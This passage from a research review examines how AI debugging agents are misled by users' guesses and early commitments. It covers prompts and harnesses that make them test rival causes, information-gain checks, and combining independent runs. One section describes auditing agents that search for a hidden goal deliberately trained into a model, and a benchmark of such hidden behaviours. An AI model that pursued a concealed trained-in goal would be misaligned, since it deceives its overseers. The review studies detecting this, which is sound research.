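The models also made fewer requests as the case went on, averaging 7.5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in the first two rounds and 26 per cent in the last, when the genetic results that would have settled the subtype were available. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). For a debugging agent, it may therefore be unwise to make the last and most decisive evidence available only on request, and the harness could supply it automatically.

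### A distracting finding at the start or the end

A randomized experiment on people tested order more directly. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases. Each case had three versions: one without a distracting finding, one with it at the beginning, and one with it at the end. One case described a man with cirrhosis who had previously had surgery for prostate cancer, and the researchers counted a diagnosis of "recurrent prostate cancer" as a mistake caused by the distraction.

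| Distracting finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Rate of mistakes linked to the distraction | Seconds spent per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Removing the distracting finding helped much more reliably than moving it from the beginning to the end. Accuracy was higher with the finding at the end, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students made nearly as many mistakes linked to it. Only an early distracting finding clearly reduced reading time. Al Essa and colleagues take this as a sign of premature closure, though they accept that students might also have read on mainly to confirm their first idea. The effect was probably larger because the students were told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct.

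This result and one of the agent experiments give reason to doubt a protocol that saves a misleading suspicion for last. Zhu and colleagues found that research agents endorsed a false conclusion most often when they met it just before writing. Laban and Hayashi likewise found that models gave too much weight to the last message as well as the first. Forensic examiners have a written record of their first reading to hold them to it. An agent would need a similar record, because otherwise putting a suspicion last could increase its influence.

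### An illustrative protocol for a debugging agent

The following protocol applies these ideas to the login fault. It is an illustration, and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | What the agent receives and does | What experiments say about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptoms | It learns that users get a 401 error after their token refreshes, and that more information will follow | Xiao and Yu tested leaving out a user's guess, but not delaying it |
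| 2. Ranked causes | It records several causes, a probability for each, and a check that would tell them apart | Nori and colleagues tested a ranked list only as part of their orchestrator |
| 3. Logs | It gets the complete logs, updates the list and notes which entries changed it | Splitting instructions did harm, but that experiment did not test logs or a recorded list |
| 4. The reporter's suspicion | It learns whom the user blames and why, and runs a check before moving that cause to the top | Late information swayed research agents strongly; the effect of the required check is untested here |

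Suppose the agent's first list has the probabilities in the second column of the next table. The logs then show that only one of the two servers rejects tokens. Suppose the probability of this pattern is 0.1 if the refresh code is at fault, 0.8 if the clocks disagree, 0.1 if browsers are sending old tokens, and 0.2 if the cause is something else. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the third column. Finally, the user blames the refresh code. Suppose users would blame it with probability 0.6 if it were the cause and 0.3 if it were not, since the error appears during a refresh either way.

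| Cause | First list | After the logs | After the user's suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refresh code cancels tokens early | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The server clocks disagree | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Browsers send old tokens | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The suspicion makes the refresh code a more likely cause, but a clock mismatch is still the leading explanation, so the next check is to compare the time on the two servers. An agent that heard the suspicion first would have started by giving the refresh code a probability of 0.67. It would end with the same figures if it then read the logs in full and updated correctly. The protocol is meant for an agent that would instead stop at 0.67, or search the logs only for lines about refreshing.

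One risk in step 2 is that the agent may defend the list once it has written it. Asking for several causes and a check for each seems safer than asking for a diagnosis, given how poorly models did after early answers. Making agents state one hypothesis before searching had little detectable effect in Xiao and Yu's experiment, so the list may do less good, and less harm, than expected. Following the forensic rule, the harness could let the agent add causes freely but require a reason based on specific evidence before it drops one.

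A team could also add a fifth step in which a new agent receives the symptoms, the logs and the suspicion in a single message and makes the final diagnosis. Laban and Hayashi's results support this, since models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one opening message as with the original instruction. The harness should assemble that message from the original evidence, because a summary by the first agent could pass on its mistaken conclusions.

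## Can an agent be made to test rival explanations?

Prompting an agent to look for evidence against its own hypothesis made several models more accurate, but it did little for others and made one less accurate. Harnesses that keep a list of rival causes and use questions to distinguish them have also improved diagnoses. With either approach, agents still often come across the right explanation and then choose another.

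### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's number task for eight language models. They tested three of the models both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A game goes like this:

1. The model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 12, −36, −36.
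2. It states its best guess at the rule, but does not learn whether the guess is right.
3. It proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit the rule.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 45 rounds, and succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

Each opening triple fits four different rules, and each of those is the hidden rule in a separate game. In one example, the rule is that all the numbers are even, but the model guesses that the second and third are equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. Both rules predict a "yes" for these triples, so the answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and favor neither rule. Trying 2, 4, 6 would have refuted the guess, because the answer would be "yes" even though the second and third numbers differ.

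Jhaveri and colleagues measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. The ratio was 0.14 for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, meaning about one test in eight contradicted the guess, and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Wason's experiment, it was 1.79 for students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the others.

A low ratio does not prove bias, because a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower. For example, 2, 4, 8 fits "all even" but would get a "no" if the rule were "all end in 6". The ratio also doesn't explain all the differences in success. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

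The team then tried two prompts from research on people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" asks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. These are the average success rates:

| Models | Usual prompt, % | Think in opposites, % | Dual goal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in thinking mode | 42 | 55 | 57 |
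| Five without it | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The paper's summary gives an average improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, but this matches only the results for models in thinking mode. The dual-goal prompt lowered the average for the other models.

Thinking in opposites may work partly because it gives the agent a method, not just a warning. In the login example, an agent that suspects the refresh code could try a new token that has never been refreshed. If one server rejects that token too, something other than the refresh code must be at fault.

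Training can have a similar effect. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests the model had proposed under the think-in-opposites prompt. Afterwards, it did about as well without the prompt as it had with it. It also became better at correcting its own mathematics. When it was told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60 per cent of one set of contest problems, compared with 33 per cent before the training. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no reliable gain on these problems. None of the models is from 2026, and the team lists debugging among the tasks that still need testing.

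### Asking for contrary evidence after a wrong guess

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions in their search harness, in the version of the task where the user names the wrong candidate. They told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points from runs with the same wrong guess but no added instruction. "Opened" is the share of runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

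| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
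| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Reading counter-evidence helps when an agent goes wrong because it hasn't read any. Sol and Luna had mostly failed to find the documents for the right candidate, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the number of runs in which they opened one. Sol regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost.

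GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening counter-evidence about as often as before, so the instruction must have changed how the model used the documents. The gain was larger than the loss from the user's wrong guess, possibly because the instruction made GLM-5 more willing to choose an answer. It had declined to answer in about a fifth of runs, whether or not the user guessed. Trying the same instruction without a guess would help test this explanation.

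MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence more often and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu did not establish why. The instruction might have lowered accuracy when the model's leading hypothesis was already right. Documents support both candidates, so an agent that looks for evidence against the right one will find some. It could then abandon the right answer if it failed to notice which documents were more reliable. A version of the test in which the user guesses correctly would measure how often an agent abandons a right answer.

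The instruction to read both sides helped less for every model that improved. This may be partly because its wording covers only the candidates the agent has already seen, so an agent that has seen only one can comply by opening a single document. Xiao and Yu describe both tests as exploratory, and they tried only one wording of each instruction, on six of their ten models.

### The Solution Investigator Agent

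A harness can enforce a search for rivals instead of relying on one sentence in a prompt. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, built such a harness for technical faults and called it the Solution Investigator Agent. One of their examples is a water pump that sometimes fails to start because of a worn starting capacitor. The agent makes separate calls to a language model for three roles, and works as follows:

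1. **Interview.** The reasoner asks the user questions one at a time, then proposes a diagnosis.
2. **List of causes.** The investigator lists possible causes from the original description alone and gives each a weight. It then goes through the interview answers in order.
3. **Counterfactual questions.** Before the investigator weighs each answer, the challenger names a finding that would count against the leading cause. If the leading cause is a permanent blockage, that finding could be that water flows normally once the pump starts.
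4. **Weight update.** An informative answer changes the weights, while "I don't know" leaves them alone. The investigator may also add one new cause, but must quote the answer that supports it.
5. **Rivals.** If the reasoner and the investigator disagree, the challenger asks a question to separate their diagnoses. If one blames the pressure switch and the other the capacitor, it could ask whether the motor hums when it fails to start, since a hum suggests that power is reaching it. If they agree, it challenges a rival that it has not yet tested. The whole investigation can use up to 20 questions.
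6. **Adjudication.** The reasoner's diagnosis stands unless a quoted observation clearly favours the investigator's and passes a separate check. The adjudicator sees the two diagnoses only as A and B.

The reasoner never sees the investigator's list or weights, so it can disagree with them. An earlier medical orchestrator by Nori and colleagues also included a role that argued against the leading diagnosis.

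The rule for changing the weights is:

new wᵢ = wᵢφᵢ / Σ wⱼφⱼ

Here wᵢ is the current weight of cause i, and φᵢ measures how well the answer fits that cause. Suppose three causes have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an answer fits the second twice as well as the other two. Multiplying each weight by its relative fit gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 gives new weights of about 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08.

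This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the harness caps how much one answer can favour one cause over another at a factor of two. If an answer were 50 times more likely under the second cause, Bayes' rule would raise that cause's probability to 0.96, but the agent would raise it only to 0.46. The cap reduces the damage from a misread answer, but it also makes the starting weights harder to overcome. A cause that starts at 0.1 needs three strong answers in its favour to overtake one that starts at 0.6.

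### The right cause was often on the list

Marozzo and Liò tested the agent on 100 cases from technical forums, running each method three times per case. A simulated user answered the questions without seeing the solution. Scores run from 0 to 100, and finding the right subsystem earns about 75, so the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. The third column gives the score of the best cause each method recorded, whether or not the method chose it.

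| Method | Score of the chosen cause | Score of the best cause recorded | Average questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3 | 81.2 | 0 |
| Up to five questions, then an answer | 72.3 | 83.3 | 5.0 |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and questions | 69.0 | 86.5 | 2.8 |
| Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning | 61.5 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| Solution Investigator Agent | 79.2 | 89.2 | 5.2 |

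Another baseline, which reasoned explicitly and chose how many questions to ask within the limit, scored 72.8. The Solution Investigator Agent's lead probably doesn't come from asking more questions, because the five-question method asked nearly as many and scored 6.9 points lower.

Every method in the table often recorded a better cause than the one it chose. Tree of Thoughts recorded an average of 21 causes per case but scored worse than the direct answer, so making an agent think of more rivals is not enough. Some of the gap between the best recorded cause and the chosen one may be unavoidable, because an agent can't identify the right cause if the user never noticed the observation that would settle it. Methods that record their intermediate ideas also have more chances to include a good one.

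The team then removed one part of the agent at a time:

| Part removed | Score of the chosen cause | Score of the best cause recorded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Structured investigation | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Counterfactual critique | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Follow-up questions | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Final adjudication | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Adding new causes | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Weight updates | 78.5 | 88.5 |

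Adding causes during the investigation affected the list of causes most, while adjudication improved only the choice from that list. The weight updates had little effect, so the limit on them may not matter much.

The results depend heavily on one model. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the investigation, played the user and scored the diagnoses. The agent still beat the reasoning-and-questions baseline by 6.2 points when GPT-5.6 Terra ran the investigation and by 7.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did, but Gemini still played the user and scored the diagnoses. The reference answers were the solutions reported in the forums, which nobody had independently verified. The 95 per cent intervals for the agent (72.7 to 83.7) and that baseline (66.8 to 79.8) also overlap.

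A further test paired ten ordinary problem descriptions with versions that included a plausible but wrong guess by the user. The wrong guess lowered the average score from 80 to 76, and the agent adopted the suggested cause in two of the ten cases. Without the guess, the agent listed the exact cause in eight cases and chose it in six. With the guess, it listed the exact cause in seven and chose it in five. Ten selected cases are too few to measure how well the agent resists misleading users. The test also included no other method, so it doesn't show that this design resists them better than a simpler one.

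Some weaker models have trouble even keeping track of which causes they have ruled out. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, had agents diagnose a simulated espresso machine. On each of up to ten turns, an agent named a fault and learned whether it was right. Random guessing without repeats would take five turns on average, but Nvidia's Nemotron 30B took 6.78. Giving the three Nemotron models a list of the faults tried and those remaining made them faster, and fewer than 8 per cent of their runs then used all ten turns.

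In that game, a rejected fault was certainly wrong, whereas debugging rarely gives such a clear answer.

### Choosing the most informative check

The Solution Investigator Agent relies on a model's judgement to find a question that separates two causes. A harness can instead calculate how much each question is likely to reveal. The usual measure is expected information gain, which Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace to work by Lindley in 1956. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

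H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 when one cause is certain and 1 bit when two causes are equally likely. The expected information gain of a check is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

Suppose the refresh code and the clock mismatch each have a 0.5 probability of having caused the failure. The agent can search the log for lines that fit the refresh theory, or it can compare the clocks on the two servers. The comparison could miss a mismatch if someone has reset the clocks since the failure.

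| Check and result | Probability if the refresh code is at fault | Probability if the clocks disagree | Expected gain of the check, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log search finds lines that fit the refresh theory | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| The clocks show different times | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Whatever the clocks show, one cause will then have a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 0.53 bits, about 13 times the expected gain from the log search.

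The calculation depends on the agent's starting beliefs. If a user's remark had convinced the agent that the refresh code was 95 per cent likely to be at fault, the same clock check would have an expected gain of only 0.12 bits. An overconfident agent could therefore skip the check it most needs. The formula also can't identify a check for a cause nobody has listed.

Choudhury and colleagues used this measure to play Twenty Questions. A model proposes several possible answers and discards any that conflict with what it has learned. It then proposes questions, estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each possible answer, and asks the question with the highest expected gain. Across six models and three subjects, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 points over simply asking the model to choose good questions. The figures for GPT-4o show which parts of the method mattered:

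| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals, % | Celebrities, % | Things, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Model judges which candidate question is most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Full calculation | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Calculation without discarding conflicting answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Calculation from the model's revised beliefs after each imagined reply | 70 | 55 | 26 |

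Choosing questions by calculation worked much better than having the model judge the same candidates itself. But the calculation failed badly on animals and things when the model could keep possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out, so careful question selection did not make up for an unreliable list of hypotheses.

*HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) applied the measure to simulated security alerts with eight possible causes. A controller outside the model chose the check with the highest expected gain per unit of cost. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B proposed reading the authentication log three times in a row. The controller chose three other checks, which raised the probability of the real cause, an exposed administration panel, from 0.11 to 0.97. Ranking checks by expected gain, rather than picking them at random, raised the share of cases completed with a verified diagnosis by 26 to 35 percentage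 points in every model that reached conclusions.

In 3,389 decisions, Llama 3.1 8B always requested another check and never reached a conclusion, even when the evidence was overwhelming. When the controller was allowed to end an investigation once a cause had a probability of at least 0.8 and a supporting observation, the completion rate rose from 0 to 91.7 per cent. The controller also completed 91.7 per cent of cases without a language model, so most of the success in this small simulated setting came from the controller.

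The controller needed the probability of each result under each cause. Liu and Wang obtained these probabilities by running every check repeatedly on cases with known causes, which a team facing an unfamiliar fault usually doesn't have. When Liu and Wang asked the models for the probabilities instead, the completion rate was only 6.9 to 37.5 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues did get useful estimates from language models, perhaps because it is easier to say whether an animal has fur than to predict what a particular company's logs will contain.

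Other systems use rougher estimates. *DiagEval* (2026) describes a system that investigates whether a failed software test is the fault of the program or of the agent testing it. The system ranks checks using preset values instead of calibrated probabilities. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a medical agent that imagines a supporting and a refuting reply to each question and works out how each reply would change its diagnoses. A debugging agent could do the same before running a check, and skip the check if neither result would change its list of possible causes. In the Twenty Questions experiment, a similar method was less accurate than the full calculation. It did better than the simple prompt in the "animals" and "celebrities" categories but worse in the "things" category.

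## Do several independent investigations do better than one?

Running several investigations helps when an agent goes wrong by chance, for instance because its first search led to the wrong directory. It helps much less when every run shares the cause of the mistake, such as a misleading bug report or a gap in the model's knowledge. The team also has to combine the diagnoses, and a majority vote seems to be a poor way to do that.

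### What independence requires

Investigations are independent here if they run in separate contexts and none can see another's hypotheses or findings. This prevents one investigation from copying another's mistake, but they can still all make the same mistake if they start from the same report and use the same model. Using different starting evidence or different models can reduce what they have in common.

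Suppose five agents each choose between two causes of the login fault, the refresh code and the clock mismatch, and each is right with probability p. If one agent's result says nothing about the others', the majority is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover three, four and five right answers. With p = 0.6 they add up to 0.683, so voting adds about 8 points. If all five agents read a report that wrongly blames the refresh code, and this lowers p to 0.4, the majority is right only 31.7 per cent of the time. The misleading report lowers a single agent's accuracy by 20 points and the group's by almost 37.

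Real bugs are a mixture of easy and misleading cases. Suppose each run is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of the bugs, and 15 per cent of the time on the rest. A single run is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of five runs is right on 99.1 per cent of the first group and 2.7 per cent of the second, or 60.6 per cent overall, so voting adds almost nothing. At least one of the five runs is right for 82 per cent of the bugs, so a better way of choosing among their answers could improve the result considerably.

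*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If ρ is the average correlation between the agents' successes, the share of N agents that are right has the variance

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the group grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated agents give the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the mixed example, ρ is about 0.56, so five agents are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

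### How much error do separate runs share?

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error copies of the same model share. They gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, collected 2.51 million answers, and averaged the answers of teams of up to thirty copies of the same model. On any one question, the copies' deviations from their average were unrelated, but the average was usually wrong. This shared error made up about 91 per cent of the variance in the typical model's errors, so a team of thirty was equivalent to about 1.1 agents with unrelated errors. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas teams with no shared error would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

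These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and no tools, so they couldn't look anything up. Debugging agents have more chances to diverge, because each search changes what they read next. Even so, for about three quarters of the bugs in DistDebug-Bench, three attempts starting from the same bug report went to the same file first.

Using different models helps a little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the mixed teams' error was 6.6 per cent lower than that of teams made of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Other studies find that different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models agree more often on wrong answers if they are related or if both are accurate. Two unrelated models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per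 cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Voting among models can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, all the models failed on the same 10. When there are options, some model will probably pick the right one by luck. Debugging agents have no list of diagnoses to choose from, so multiple-choice results probably overstate what a group of them can do.

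A group of unequal models can do worse than its best member. Chen tested all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models on a hard test, and the majority vote averaged 10 points below the best model in the trio. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models scored 84.3 per cent by majority vote, while the best one alone scored 90.5 per cent. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. But in another of Chen's tests, where the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three attempts by the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

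These experiments varied the models and kept the question the same. If a user's guess misleads the agents, leaving it out of some runs addresses the problem more directly than varying the models. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a wrong guess lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43.5 points, and repeated Luna runs with the same guess would all have that disadvantage.

### Separate attempts against early commitment

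Separate runs help more when the agent's own first steps cause the trouble. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) cut off a small reasoning model's failed attempts at contest mathematics after 100 to 1,600 tokens and had the model continue from there. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer, which is expected because a longer piece of a failed attempt is more likely to contain the fatal mistake. The more useful result is that a single line of reasoning soon stopped improving as its token budget grew, while a majority vote over several separate attempts kept improving with the same total budget.

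Wen and colleagues then trained models to write up to eight separate lines of reasoning and an answer based on all of them. Compared with a single line, average accuracy rose by 12.3 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7.5 per cent for one with 7 billion. The gains over a majority vote were smaller, at 4.3 and 2.0 per cent. The method added 7.1 per cent to the waiting time, because the hardware can process several lines of reasoning almost as fast as one. The delay may be longer in debugging, where each agent also runs searches and tests and may need its own copy of the system.

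Cheng and colleagues compared separate attempts with repeated refinement. They had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, then repeatedly gave it its latest answer as a draft to improve. Average accuracy across 16 such sequences gradually declined, while a majority vote over separate attempts by the same model improved steadily as the number of attempts grew. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most harmed by wrong drafts, so refinement might work better with another model.

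In both experiments the problem statement was sound and all the attempts read it. Neither shows that separate attempts would overcome a misleading one.

### Many investigators with one hidden goal to find

Finding a model's hidden goal resembles debugging more than contest mathematics does. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that had to discover a goal researchers had trained into a model. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single investigator succeeded 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

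A strict majority vote could not have done this. If each investigator is right with probability 0.13, a majority of five is right less than 2 per cent of the time. The outer agent must have picked out findings that only a minority had made, or combined partial findings. More attempts alone could also explain much of the gain, since four independent runs would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic's main comparison is between one investigation and many, so it doesn't show what a single investigator could do with the same total budget. Anthropic also developed and tested the agents on the same game, and warns that this may make the results unrepresentative.

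*AuditBench* (2026) extends this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, but it compares tools rather than the number of investigators. It found that agents can fail to make good use of accurate hypotheses that a tool produces. An outer agent could likewise receive the right answer from one of its investigators and not use it.

### A fresh session as reviewer

A cheaper design uses one session to do the work and a new one to check it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. One error made a calendar function count Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions:

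| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | The full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

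The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It did not reliably beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or the fresh session that was given the request (p = 0.057).

The first version of the paper reported clear wins over all three, but these came from the first of three runs. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2 per cent in that run and about 24 to 25 per cent in the other two. Song later excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92 per cent of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, all three comparisons would still be statistically significant. The reviews also differed in language, since the fresh sessions wrote in English and the others in Korean, the language of the material.

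Song now advises only that anyone who wants a second review should get it from a fresh session. Even the best reviewers found little more than a quarter of the errors, so a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. A reviewer that reads a finished diagnosis has it in its initial context, so an agent that starts again from the symptoms is more independent, though this takes more work.

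### Voting, judging and pooling the evidence

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining eight separate runs. The paper's own method gives the runs to another agent, which can list the final answers, search a run for keywords and read any part of it. The table gives the results for GLM-4.7-Flash on hard web-search questions, on medical questions that need long answers, and on all six sets of tasks. The last column shows the extra cost on top of the eight runs.

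| Method | Web search, % | Medical answers, score | Average of six | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, for comparison | 27.4 | 8.7 | 30.0 | n/a |
| Majority vote | 32.7 | not possible | 32.8 | none |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 51.3 | 9.9 | 39.0 | none |
| A model merges the final answers | 53.3 | 15.7 | 42.6 | 3.7% |
| A model merges summaries of the runs | 55.3 | 7.4 | 41.2 | 41% |
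| An agent searches the full runs | 56.0 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 5.7% |

At least one of the eight runs had the right answer to 59 per cent of the web-search questions. The majority vote found it in only 32.7 per cent of cases, while the agent that searched the runs came close to the 59 per cent limit. The agent's average lead over merging the final answers was 5.3 points for this model and 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5, the strongest of the three models tested. The averages are somewhat unfair to voting, because three of the six tasks have answers that cannot be put to a vote, and Lee and colleagues used the single-run score for those. All the methods require eight runs, which are by far the largest cost.

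Voting works well for short answers because two runs that reach the same answer write the same thing. Diagnoses rarely match word for word. One agent might report a clock mismatch, another might report that the second server rejects valid tokens, and a third might blame both the clocks and the refresh code. Someone has to decide which of these diagnoses agree before counting votes.

A vote also doesn't account for what each agent has checked. Suppose four agents search only the refresh code and blame it, while a fifth compares the clocks and finds them 90 seconds apart. The vote is four to one for the wrong cause. The four agents' agreement adds almost no evidence, because the untidy code they found would have been there whichever cause was real. A judge that reads the trajectories can see that only the fifth agent ran a check that distinguishes between the two causes.

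A judge can still choose the wrong report. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that more runs raised the chance that at least one was right, but that the agents were unreliable at recognising which one. A debugging team may be safer using the disagreement between reports to choose the next check, such as comparing the clocks again, than asking a model which report sounds best.

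### When investigators exchange findings

Agents that read one another's conclusions are no longer independent, so their later agreement is weaker evidence. In the estimation experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent but left the shared error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. A user who saw the debating agents converge might have trusted the result more, with little additional reason to do so.

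Exchange can still be useful when the agents have found different facts. In the login example, one agent could tell the other four about the 90-second gap, which is evidence they lack, rather than only giving its opinion that the clocks are to blame. It seems sensible to have each agent record its diagnosis before any exchange, so that the team can still see what the agents concluded separately.

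Agents can also collaborate in small, separate groups. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, had 100 agents work on long tasks such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. Separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. However, this method needs a program to score every attempt so that the best can be kept. A failing test can score a repair, but a written diagnosis usually has no such test.

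*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a workflow for investigating problems with driverless mining trucks, developed with Volvo Autonomous Solutions. Each investigation starts from a brief ticket and a recording of several gigabytes. If the ticket names a suspected cause, only one analyst agent sees it, and that agent must look for evidence both for and against it. Four other agents get a neutral description of the symptoms and use different methods, such as tracing function calls or reviewing recent code changes. All the agents work in separate sessions. Another model then rates their hypotheses, ranking those that several agents reached higher.

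On 12 past incidents, the workflow's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model and tools. The workflow's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Two extra cases are weak evidence of an advantage, and the same money would have paid for about nine single-agent runs, which might have done as well. The individual cases are more informative. In one, the single agent followed a misleading theory from the ticket. In another, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory produced a fully correct hypothesis, so deleting the theory altogether would probably have meant missing the answer.

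The Volvo analysts are only partly independent, because they use the same model and start from the same timeline of events, which the workflow extracts from the recording once. In an earlier version, each agent searched the recording itself, and the median cost was more than twice as high. The shared timeline saves money, but if it omits the decisive event, all the agents may miss that event unless one of them queries the logs again. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between agents that had each searched the recording.

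It is also hard to tell whether such a workflow has explained a failure correctly. One of two human experts accepted a top-three explanation in 4 of the 12 cases, and the other in 9.
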